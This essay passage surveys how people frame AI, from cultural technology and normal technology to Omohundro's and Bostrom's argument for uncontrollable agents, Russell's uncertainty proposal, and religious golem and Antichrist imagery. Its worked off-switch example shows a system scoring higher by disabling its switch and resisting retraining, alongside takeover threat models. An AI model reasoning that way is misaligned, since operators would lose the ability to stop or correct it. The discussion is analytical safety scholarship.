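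### Large models as cultural technologies

AI may have more in common with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies than with electricity. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), whose fields are political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, argue for the comparison with these older systems in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They point out that each system lets people use information that other people have gathered. For example, a buyer does not need to know why copper is scarce, because the market price summarises what thousands of producers and customers know. The price is a useful summary, though it leaves a lot out.

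On this account, a large model does something similar with human culture, compressing an enormous amount of text and images and letting people rework them, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the workers who rated the model's answers. The Vatican expresses much the same idea in religious terms when it calls AI a "pale reflection" of humanity.

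Farrell and colleagues think people mistake these systems for agents because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. The physicist Scott Hawley felt this temptation himself. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he recalls being filled with joy when a small program learned to add binary numbers. He rebuilt its calculations in a spreadsheet, and still felt a similar excitement two years later. He also describes the opposite habit, in which people stop calling a system intelligent once they are used to it and say it is "just" speech recognition. If both habits are common, people's feelings about whether AI is somebody or a mere tool are not good evidence of what it is.

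The comparison with markets and bureaucracies gives little reassurance that AI can be controlled. Farrell and colleagues note that central banks managed the economy through a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 financial crisis were building. They say that thinking of AI as a cultural technology *increases* its potential impact. They expect struggles over who profits, because the companies that distribute information want to get it cheaply from the people who produce it. Societies eventually restrained print with libel law and markets with financial regulators, but only after long efforts.

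A cultural technology can also be an agent. Developers can connect a model trained on human writing to software that lets it buy things or send messages. Farrell and colleagues allow that some future system might have human-like abilities to learn about the world, but deny that making current models bigger will produce one. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, but a system can be an agent in the AI safety sense without having motives.

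### Bryson's case for owning robots

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues more about how people should treat machines than about what machines are. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she holds that robots are property whose goals and behaviour humans determine, directly or by deciding how the robots learn. She thinks treating robots as persons harms people by drawing time and care away from those who need them and by letting makers and owners avoid responsibility. If a court could hold a warehouse robot liable for crushing a worker, the company that skimped on its sensors might pay nothing.

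Bryson concludes that engineers have a duty not to build machines to which people would owe moral obligations. She thinks a robot's status as a tool is partly a design decision, so her case doesn't require proof that a machine could never be more than a tool. But if someone built a machine that could suffer, owning it would look a lot like the household slavery Aristotle described. She later conceded that the word "slave" inevitably recalls the history of human slavery.

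Her argument is strong on blame but weaker on control, because people can determine how a machine learns without determining what it learns, as the coin game shows.

### Heidegger, Ellul and Winner on neutrality

Heidegger objected to the instrumental definition, arguing that technology also changes how the world appears to people. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river appear as a supplier of water power. Even the scenery becomes something the tourist industry keeps available for visitors. Heidegger called this way of seeing "enframing" (*Gestell*) and thought it turned everything, including people, into stock waiting for use. Someone applying this to AI could point to novelists whose life's work becomes training data. Heidegger also thought that the wish to master technology belongs to the same way of seeing, which challenges anyone whose answer to AI is better control. But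 he offers regulators no way to tell a safer system from a more dangerous one.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, a Protestant, used "technique" to mean all the methods people have rationally devised for efficiency, from machines to advertising. In *The Technological Society* (1954) he argued that technique is self-augmenting. Each advance makes others possible and causes problems that seem to need more technique, and many people push it forward by making small improvements in their own jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that defenders should use AI to find security flaws before attackers with AI do fits this pattern. But they reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and there is some historical support for their view. By their account, a public backlash over safety severely limited nuclear power in many countries.

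Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued more specifically in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technology's design can favour some groups over others. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses, and so poor and Black visitors, away from the beaches. Later scholars disputed that story. The mechanical tomato harvester is a better example, because no one had to intend the harm. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade. Winner also argued that some technologies require a certain kind of politics, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. Müller makes a milder version of the point when he writes that every technology makes some uses easier, and therefore more frequent, so technologies must be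 designed responsibly as well as used responsibly.

All three deny that technology is neutral, as Leo XIV does, but none of their arguments requires AI to be an agent, just as the harvester hurt small farmers without having any intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly everything Winner says, and they argue that if AI is normal technology, inequality and mass surveillance deserve more attention than a machine takeover. Ellul poses the more serious challenge to their position. If nobody directs technological change as a whole, people could lose control of it through thousands of sensible decisions, even while every machine does what its owner wants.

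### How the normal-technology authors responded to stronger systems

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the pair suggested that these readers might have misunderstood it. This reply is consistent with their argument, which concerns what happens after a model leaves the laboratory, but it also means that better models alone cannot refute the thesis. They admit that their worldview can seem almost tautological to those who hold it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of their original essay to people wanting it to be true, which may be right but has no bearing on whether the thesis is true.

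In 2026 they continued to work on the gap between what AI can do and what it does dependably. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they co-wrote, proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. A business could plan around an agent that fails on the same predictable 10 percent of tasks every time, but not around one that fails on a random 10 percent.

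In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged part of the case that AI is a normal technology. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs, given that American unemployment was below five percent and even occupations that seemed vulnerable were growing. He disagreed about safety, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

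In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that slow diffusion does not protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

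Kapoor and Narayanan still preferred resilience to restrictions. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and defenders came to rely on these tools even though anyone could download them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could delay wider access by a few months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such a delay could be useful, and they have little objection to voluntary testing before release. They fear that anything stricter would lead to permanent government control over what people may build and publish.

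Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the weakness in their position. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of this. If it does not improve, they expect it to fall back on restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

Their exchange with Thompson was about human attackers. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, when no customer was using OpenAI's agents. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. Control may still be possible through the stricter limits they recommend on what a system can reach. But developers would need those limits during testing, before slow adoption can give anyone extra time.

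## The philosophical case that AI may become an uncontrollable agent

The philosophical case for seeing AI as a threat begins with machines that do what people tell them. Its main proponents ask what would happen if a system pursued a slightly wrong goal very effectively and someone tried to stop it. Their argument does not require the system to hate humans or long for freedom.

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he added, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Much of the later argument is about whether turning off the power would work.

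### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

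He compared the operators of such machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Operators can likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. If a factory's program maximises the production of bottles, the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Wiener also used two stories, which he retold in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book partly named after the artificial servant of Jewish legend. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that a machine has killed their son, and offers them £200. The apprentice could not stop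 the broom, and the couple left out a condition that no parent would think to state, that the money must not come from their son's death. Wiener expected automation to be as "literal-minded" as magic. He feared that a machine trained on war games would win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

Fables are weak evidence about machines, because their authors choose the cruellest reading of every wish. Wiener's better argument was that people rely on feedback. They usually get what they want by checking their progress and changing course, which they can't do if nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished. He therefore wanted people to stay involved, for instance by having an expert translator correct a translation machine as it learned.

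He put less trust in failsafe devices. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself when it breaks, but only if someone has recognised that it might otherwise explode. This is an early objection to the circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They have a partial answer, since a delivery system without access to the bank account cannot empty it, even for a reason nobody foresaw.

### Good's intelligence explosion

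I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines was hopeful at first. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century.

In his best-known sentence, Good called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits it, which makes the sentence sound like an unconditional promise. The condition is also circular, because a machine that reliably tells people how to control it is already largely under control.

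I. J. Good added to Wiener's worry the possibility that machines could improve themselves quickly. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could learn from bankruptcy and program the next factory better, but rapid self-improvement might leave people little time to learn between the last harmless system and the first uncontrollable one. Good did not show that each improvement would make the next one easier, and progress could slow if improvements became harder. However, a system does not have to improve itself to evade an off switch, so the main argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

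### Four premises

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these worries into a more general argument. It has four premises:

1. Capability and goals can vary independently, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal.
2. It is hard to specify the goals that people really want a system to have, and hard to instil them.
3. Most goals give a system a reason to avoid being stopped.
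4. A more capable system is better able to act on that reason.

If all four are true, developers who keep building more capable agents may eventually build one with the wrong goal that nobody can stop.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's goals and capability can vary independently, like the perpendicular axes of a graph. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could apply this skill to curing disease or to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible, not that every goal would be equally easy to build in.

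Omohundro gives an example of why goals are hard to specify. Suppose a chess robot stores a count of its wins in memory, and its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible. The robot can simply change the number without playing chess. Designers could instead try to describe the outcome they want in the world, but that is difficult for anything more complicated than chess. Even a correct description may not be enough, because training can instil a different goal, as it did in the coin game.

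For the third premise, Omohundro also used a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that plans ahead to win has a reason to avoid being unplugged. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that the robot would also try to copy itself and take resources from others, and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is misleading because his argument does not depend on the robot having a personality.

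Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, but we would not say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal can matter even more to an agent than survival. The delivery system would lose nothing by shutting down if a copy would finish the round, but the round might never get finished if the operator changed the system's goal. This is a problem for The Gospel Coalition's advice to retrain a chatbot that misbehaves, because retraining is what a system with long-term goals would have most reason to resist. In some cases an agent might still change its own goals, for example to win the trust of others if they could check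 that the change was real.

### A worked example with an off switch

Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing to finish it. There is a 10 percent chance that an operator will switch it off first, and otherwise it is certain to finish. Its expected score, meaning its average over many such cases, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the off switch, its expected score rises to 1. A system that always picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no feelings, malice or will to live.

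The result depends on a score that ignores human approval. The system gets 1 for finishing the task even if the operator wanted it to stop. The example also assumes that the system can reach the switch, can work out what disabling it would do, and loses nothing by disabling it. If tampering took enough effort to lower the system's chance of finishing to 80 percent, it would do better to leave the switch alone. That protection could disappear if a more capable system could tamper with less effort.

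The designers could subtract 0.5 for tampering with the switch. If they always caught it, the expected score for tampering would fall from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.9 for leaving the switch alone, and the system would leave it alone. If they caught it only one time in ten, the average penalty would be 0.05, and tampering would still have the higher expected score, at 0.95.

Designers could also give the system a score of 1 whenever someone stopped it. Its expected score would then be 1 with or without the switch, so it would have no reason to disable the switch or to keep it working. If the designers accidentally set the score for being stopped at 1.2, the system would do best by provoking the operator into stopping it.

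In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a more fundamental change. He wants machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are. In the example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that finishing the task is worth 1 to the operator, and a 10 percent chance that it is harmful and worth −1. The operator knows which is true and will stop the system only if the task is harmful. With a working switch, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Without the switch, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The system now has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the operator has information that it lacks.

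The system loses this reason if it is certain that the task is good and still expects the operator might stop it. It would also have a reason to disable the switch if the operator pressed it at random. The bigger difficulty is giving a system Russell's aim in the first place, which returns to the second premise. But the example shows that resistance to being stopped follows from particular kinds of goal, not from intelligence alone. Omohundro partly allows for this in the paper's abstract, where he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

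### Which premise each critic denies

Philosophers in Kant's tradition deny that capability and goals are independent. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and move anyone who fully understands them, a system could be excellent at planning without fully understanding them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the narrower claim that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals.

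In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Müller and the philosopher Michael Cannon found a weakness in Bostrom's definition. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that overtakes humans in everything needs general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on its goals. But goals are plausibly independent of capability only when capability is the narrower skill of choosing means. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a system might reflect on its goals and keep them. Many intelligent people have done so with cruel goals, so I think this reply succeeds against anyone who expects intelligence to bring safety automatically.

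Few critics deny that goals are hard to specify, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difficulty as an ordinary engineering problem. Some recent evidence supports them. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Developers have since trained large language models on human writing, and these models can easily explain why a couple who wish for £200 do not want it as compensation for their son's death. The monkey's paw is therefore a poor illustration of current AI. The coin game is a better one, because a system can have information about what people want and still pursue something else.

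Several critics dispute the claim that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid being stopped. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers let it search. Unplugging is not a move in chess, so more computing power would never lead the program to prevent it. This is right about chess programs but much less reassuring about an agent that can send messages, run code and act on websites, since some of its possible actions may affect its operator.

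In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those instincts, and that machines lack them. But the worked example involves no such instincts, so their objection does not address Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more damaging criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), where he uses decision theory to test what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that they would tend somewhat to preserve their desires and keep their options open, but he did not find all the shared means that Bostrom predicts. He concluded that this gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. However, developers do not choose goals at random, so the result for real systems could be better or worse.

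The whole argument assumes that large models are agents with goals of their own, an assumption Farrell and colleagues reject. Experiments are needed to determine whether current systems behave like agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the fourth premise, because they think people can stop capability from turning into power. Omohundro said in his talk that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. That shows the system would have a reason to look for a way past a barrier, but a well-built barrier may not have one.

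The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people may give AI control voluntarily. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that firms will hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and that competition will force reluctant firms to follow. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If Growiec and Prettner are right, an AI system could gain power without having to defeat its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to punish careless firms, so this part of the dispute is more about economics than about minds.

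### A rival species and a single chance

The four premises do not by themselves lead to human extinction, since a system could evade its operator and then do little harm. The further step is that an AI might divert scarce resources that humans need to survive. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI, considered this danger more plausible than a resentful "robot rebellion", which it dismissed as science fiction.

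In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares AI with a new species. He points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although gorillas are stronger. Humans gained this position through a modest advantage in general intelligence, which let them develop language, technology and complex societies. Humanity's fate could similarly come to depend on machines.

The gorilla comparison shows how a more capable group could harm a weaker one without hating it. But gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans learned or test them before release, as developers can with AI. Human power also came from knowledge shared over many generations, so it does not show what one clever machine could do alone.

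Others compare AI with aliens. Grey and Segerie quote Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, who said in 2023 that words like "good" and "evil" do not really make sense for such systems. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like humans than an alien, because an alien would at least have evolved. Models trained on human writing fit this description less well than the systems he had in mind, although a model that sounds human may not have human goals.

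In Entman's terms, this framing presents the problem as a conflict with a more capable rival and the cause as goals that differ from human ones. Any moral blame falls on the people who build such a system recklessly, and the remedy is precaution. The word "rival" can mislead because it implies hostility, which the argument does not assume. Growiec and Prettner state that an AI takeover requires no consciousness or hostility, only a conflict between objectives, for example over energy or computing power.

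People who believe that humanity will get only one chance to align AI see precaution as urgent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Growiec and Prettner cite them for the claim that developers must solve alignment on the "first critical try", because nobody can correct a misaligned system once it has taken control.

Developers can practise on weaker systems first, but what they learn might not apply to a system capable enough to take control, since a system that cannot escape has no opportunity to show whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability and experience to grow together, with many smaller failures along the way. If they are right, there may never be a single decisive test.

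### Who holds this view in 2026

Supporters of the threat framing vary widely in confidence. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book expresses near certainty, whereas Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, thinks humanity will probably survive. In 2023, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify how extinction would happen, so signing it is not evidence that someone accepts all four premises. Bengio also led the 2026 safety report that found no immediate risk of loss of control from current systems. That finding is consistent with the threat argument, which is about more capable systems.

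Dario Amodei warns about powerful agents and runs a company that builds them, so critics can reasonably ask whether he believes his own warnings. He could answer that if others will build such systems anyway, it is better for cautious developers to be among the leaders. That answer is weaker if his company's work speeds up everyone else, which may be one reason he now wants the industry to coordinate its pace.

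Growiec and Prettner make an economic case for precaution. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a large amount to reduce the risk of extinction, even if that risk were low. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. That preference depends especially on whether extra wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit. If it can, the possible gains could outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still pay a great deal for safety. Critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it at an earlier step, because it relies on a probability of extinction.

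## Jewish and Christian warnings about golems, idols and the Antichrist

Jewish and Christian writers told stories about dangerous man-made things long before computers. In some of these stories the thing escapes control, as Omohundro's chess robot might. In others it does nothing, and the harm comes from people who trust it or use it to rule.

### The golem of the Talmud

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human figure that someone makes, usually from clay, and brings to life. The legend grew from a few lines of the Babylonian Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and teaching (Sanhedrin 65b). In the translation published by the Posen Library as *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, because only sin separates them from God. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no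 answer. Zeira concludes that one of his colleagues made him, and orders the man, "Return to your dust!" Two other rabbis study a book of creation every Friday, make a calf and eat it.

Rava's man never disobeys anyone, and the Talmud does not condemn Rava for making him. Later (67b), the sage Abaye uses the calf as an example of magic that the law fully permits. This is the basis for reading the golem as a permitted human creation that needs supervision by someone who is competent to examine it and able to destroy it, as Zeira did.

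Other Jewish sources are less permissive. Sefaria's study sheet *Artificial Intelligence* places Rava's man next to a legend in which the prophet Jeremiah rebukes the sage Ben Sira for making a golem. Ben-Chaim argues in *Talmudic Metaphors* that only God creates, so the story of Rava's man must be a metaphor. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Judah ben Barzillai's 12th-century commentary included legends in which such creation was only for contemplation. When the sages in these legends wanted to eat the calf they had created, they forgot everything they had learned. The Jewish Museum Berlin describes medieval instructions for making a golem, which warn that even small errors can have grave consequences.

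Zeira's test would not work on a chatbot, which would answer him fluently. The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that the man stayed silent because Rava had not given him a large language model such as ChatGPT. A modern Zeira would need a different way to tell a person from a product, and more than a conversation to find out whether the product was safe.

### The golem of Prague

In the later and more famous story, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, makes a clay golem to serve his community. It works on weekdays, and before each Sabbath he removes the name of God that gives it life. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild until the rabbi tears the name away. In another popular episode, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fetch water but not when to stop, and it floods the house.

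Only the flood story is about literal obedience, and its plot is nearly the same as that of Goethe's enchanted broom, which Wiener used alongside the golem. A clearer instruction would have prevented the flood. Nobody gave a bad instruction in the story of the forgotten Sabbath. The golem could be switched off, but the one man responsible for doing so was busy. The remedy would be a second person who checks, or a golem that stops unless someone renews its permission to work.

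The Prague story is much younger than the Talmud. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* describes a dispute over a Brooklyn rabbi's claim that nobody credited Loew with a golem before Yudel Rosenberg's book of 1909. An anonymous opponent answered with six supposed proofs. Printed versions survive from the first half of the 19th century, so Rosenberg did not invent the whole legend, but they appeared some two centuries after Loew's death. The disobedient or over-literal golem is therefore mostly a modern figure. It may still be a good warning, but people who present it as ancient Jewish wisdom about machines overstate its authority.

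Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, applied the golem story to a real computer. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, finished a new machine, he suggested that its builder, Chaim Pekeris, name it "Golem Aleph", after the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why. In his address on 17 June 1965, Scholem said that Loew's golem depended on combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, while the one in Rehovot used only 0 and 1. He ended by asking the golem and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world. The request was partly a joke, but he addressed it to both the machine and the man in charge of it, and so did not choose between the two readings.

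### Idols that need no will of their own

Unlike a golem, an idol can do harm without moving. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides thought idolatry began when people reasoned that God had given the stars an honoured place and would be pleased if they honoured the stars too, as a king likes people to respect his ministers. Later generations kept honouring the stars but forgot God. In this account the stars do nothing, and the first worshippers mean well. Someone applying this account to AI would worry less about a cult than about a family that consults a chatbot on religious questions for convenience, and whose children then never think of asking anyone else.

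An essay from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, an American Christian research centre, makes the Protestant version of the argument. It describes people already asking AI for moral and spiritual guidance, and a former Google employee, Anthony Levandowski, who founded a religious movement around AI. It warns that users may come to treat language models as the final authority on truth because the models draw on so much knowledge. The essay mainly argues that humanity's "gravest mistake" would be to make idols of machines at the cost of people's souls, rather than to build machines that could overpower people on earth.

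That ranking follows if idolatry leads to eternal destruction, as the essay holds, but a reader who doesn't believe this has no reason to accept the ranking. The essay also argues from the Bible that humans will still be on earth when Christ returns, and that AI therefore will not make them extinct. A Christian who is confident of this could still have reason to fear a disaster that killed most people.

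The practical advice does not depend on the ranking. The essay's rule is that technology may support people in roles such as pastor, parent or friend but may not replace them. A pastor may use an AI search engine for research but should not let a chatbot lead the congregation. This distinction is more useful than a general warning against trusting machines, because people have good reason to trust reliable machines with many jobs. The essay's objection that AI makes things up is weaker, since developers may reduce the errors, and a chatbot that was nearly always right would tempt people more.

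Jewish and Christian leaders took a similar position in a joint statement on AI ethics, signed in Rome on 22 October 2025. They held that humans must reject AI systems "replacing human friends, romantic partners, and religious authorities", as quoted in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025). They share the worry about dependence and name addictive design as one cause, though they do not use the word "idol" in that passage. Companies can therefore do something about this danger, although the machine has no will and the final choice belongs to the user.

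### The image of the Beast

The book of Revelation describes an idol that is brought to life like a golem. In chapter 13, a beast rises from the sea and rules the world. A second beast persuades people to make an image of the first, then gives the image breath so that it can speak and have anyone who refuses to worship it killed. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark on the right hand or forehead. Many scholars think the chapter refers to the Roman Empire and its cult of the emperor.

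Some Christians read Revelation 13 as a forecast, taking the speaking image to be AI and the mark to be digital identity or payment systems. The theologian Michael Christensen grew up among Pentecostals and evangelicals who charted the last days. In *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, he recalls that such predictions were terrifying but also comforting, because they suggested that a faithful few might escape.

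Attempts to match Revelation 13 to modern technology have a poor record as predictions. Earlier interpreters found the mark of the beast in bar codes and credit cards, and if a method can fit each new technology to the text, there is little reason to believe its latest match. The chapter is more useful as a description of how power works. The image speaks and kills, but the second beast gave it breath, and it serves a ruler who controls trade. This is closer to a government using AI for surveillance than to a machine with its own goals.

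### Thiel's Antichrist promises safety

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, uses end-times teaching against people who want to restrain AI. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect to oppose Christ before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

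Thiel's reasoning starts from two works of fiction in which a single ruler gains power over the world, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. He praised both in the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an interview on prophecy and technology. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II* also records his complaint that they share a "plot hole" in how the ruler takes power. He argues that people who fear nuclear war, climate change or AI will submit to a ruler who offers "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5:3. Because the dangers are global, the ruler's power would have to be global too. Thiel links the mark of the beast to financial surveillance, which already makes it hard for people to hide their money from governments.

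According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also expects the Antichrist's world state to be stagnant and regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, people who slow AI down remove the best defence against this tyranny and also provide the excuse for it.

Part of this argument deserves a serious answer from people who work on AI risk, because a world tyranny that nobody could ever remove is an existential risk by the usual definition. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* sympathetically presents Thiel's point that people fear Armageddon too much and the Antichrist too little. Anyone who proposes a global authority over AI should explain who could restrain that authority.

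Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from coordination to a world state. Governments have agreed to limit nuclear tests and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer without coming under a common ruler. A national law that requires companies to test their models is even further from world government. Thiel would have to show why rules about AI would lead to a world state when so many other rules have not.

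Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and in July he and Sam Wolfe published a second essay in the religious journal *First Things*. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the essay's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of ethics and global coordination. Lichtenberg also cites reports that Thiel now thinks Leo XIV is unwittingly serving the same process by being open to AI regulation.

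Lichtenberg objects that this closes the debate, because nobody can discuss a rule in good faith if its supporters are serving the Antichrist. A deeper problem is that nothing supporters of regulation do could count in their favour. If the Antichrist seems kind and promises safety, a sincere and well-liked campaigner fits the description better than a cynical one.

### Theologians' replies to Thiel

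Several replies concern the *katechon*, a Greek word in 2 Thessalonians for whatever holds the Antichrist back. Christensen points out that Paul never explains what it is. Thiel told his audience that America was the natural candidate for the katechon, and also for the Antichrist. But a regulator who holds back a dangerous technology could claim to be the katechon just as easily, and there is no way to tell from the verse which of them is right.

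In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026) agrees with Thiel that technology could become an instrument of total control and that peace can conceal injustice. He objects that Thiel's remedies, such as faster technology, less regulation and competition between powers, would make the feared outcome more likely. Surveillance systems of the kind Palantir sells could help a tyrant keep control. Thiel's financial interest in the business doesn't prove him wrong, since people can profit from true beliefs, but Spadaro's objection doesn't depend on that interest.

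Spadaro also thinks Thiel misuses the ideas of his old teacher René Girard, who held that societies keep the peace by uniting against a scapegoat and that Christianity exposes this as unjust. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* similarly argues that Girard's work dissects violence and could never make it holy. In Girard's terms, calling a few unpopular campaigners the Antichrist's soldiers looks more like scapegoating than like exposing it.

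Solovyov's story is also awkward for Thiel. Its Antichrist does bring peace, and he wins over most Christians by giving each church what it has always wanted. An elder then asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. His lack of faith exposes him, so a reader could accept the whole story and still support safety tests for AI.

### What religious leaders have asked governments to do

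The evangelical letter to President Trump of 21 May 2025, in which Moore and Rodriguez distinguished tools from uncontrollable machines, is more favourable to the AI industry than that distinction suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces the text, in which the signatories write of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win." They also ask for an advisory council that includes people of faith and ethicists. Fox News initially counted 18 pastors and faith leaders as signatories, and a copy from January 2026 lists 32 names, including Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, and the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters.

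These signatories have all three kinds of fear. They fear machine agency when they reject uncontrollable "smarter-than-human machines", and human misuse when they mention "nefarious actors". Their spiritual fear is of a world where people have no guardrails and no need to work. They do not say what America should do if it can only win the race by building the machine they reject.

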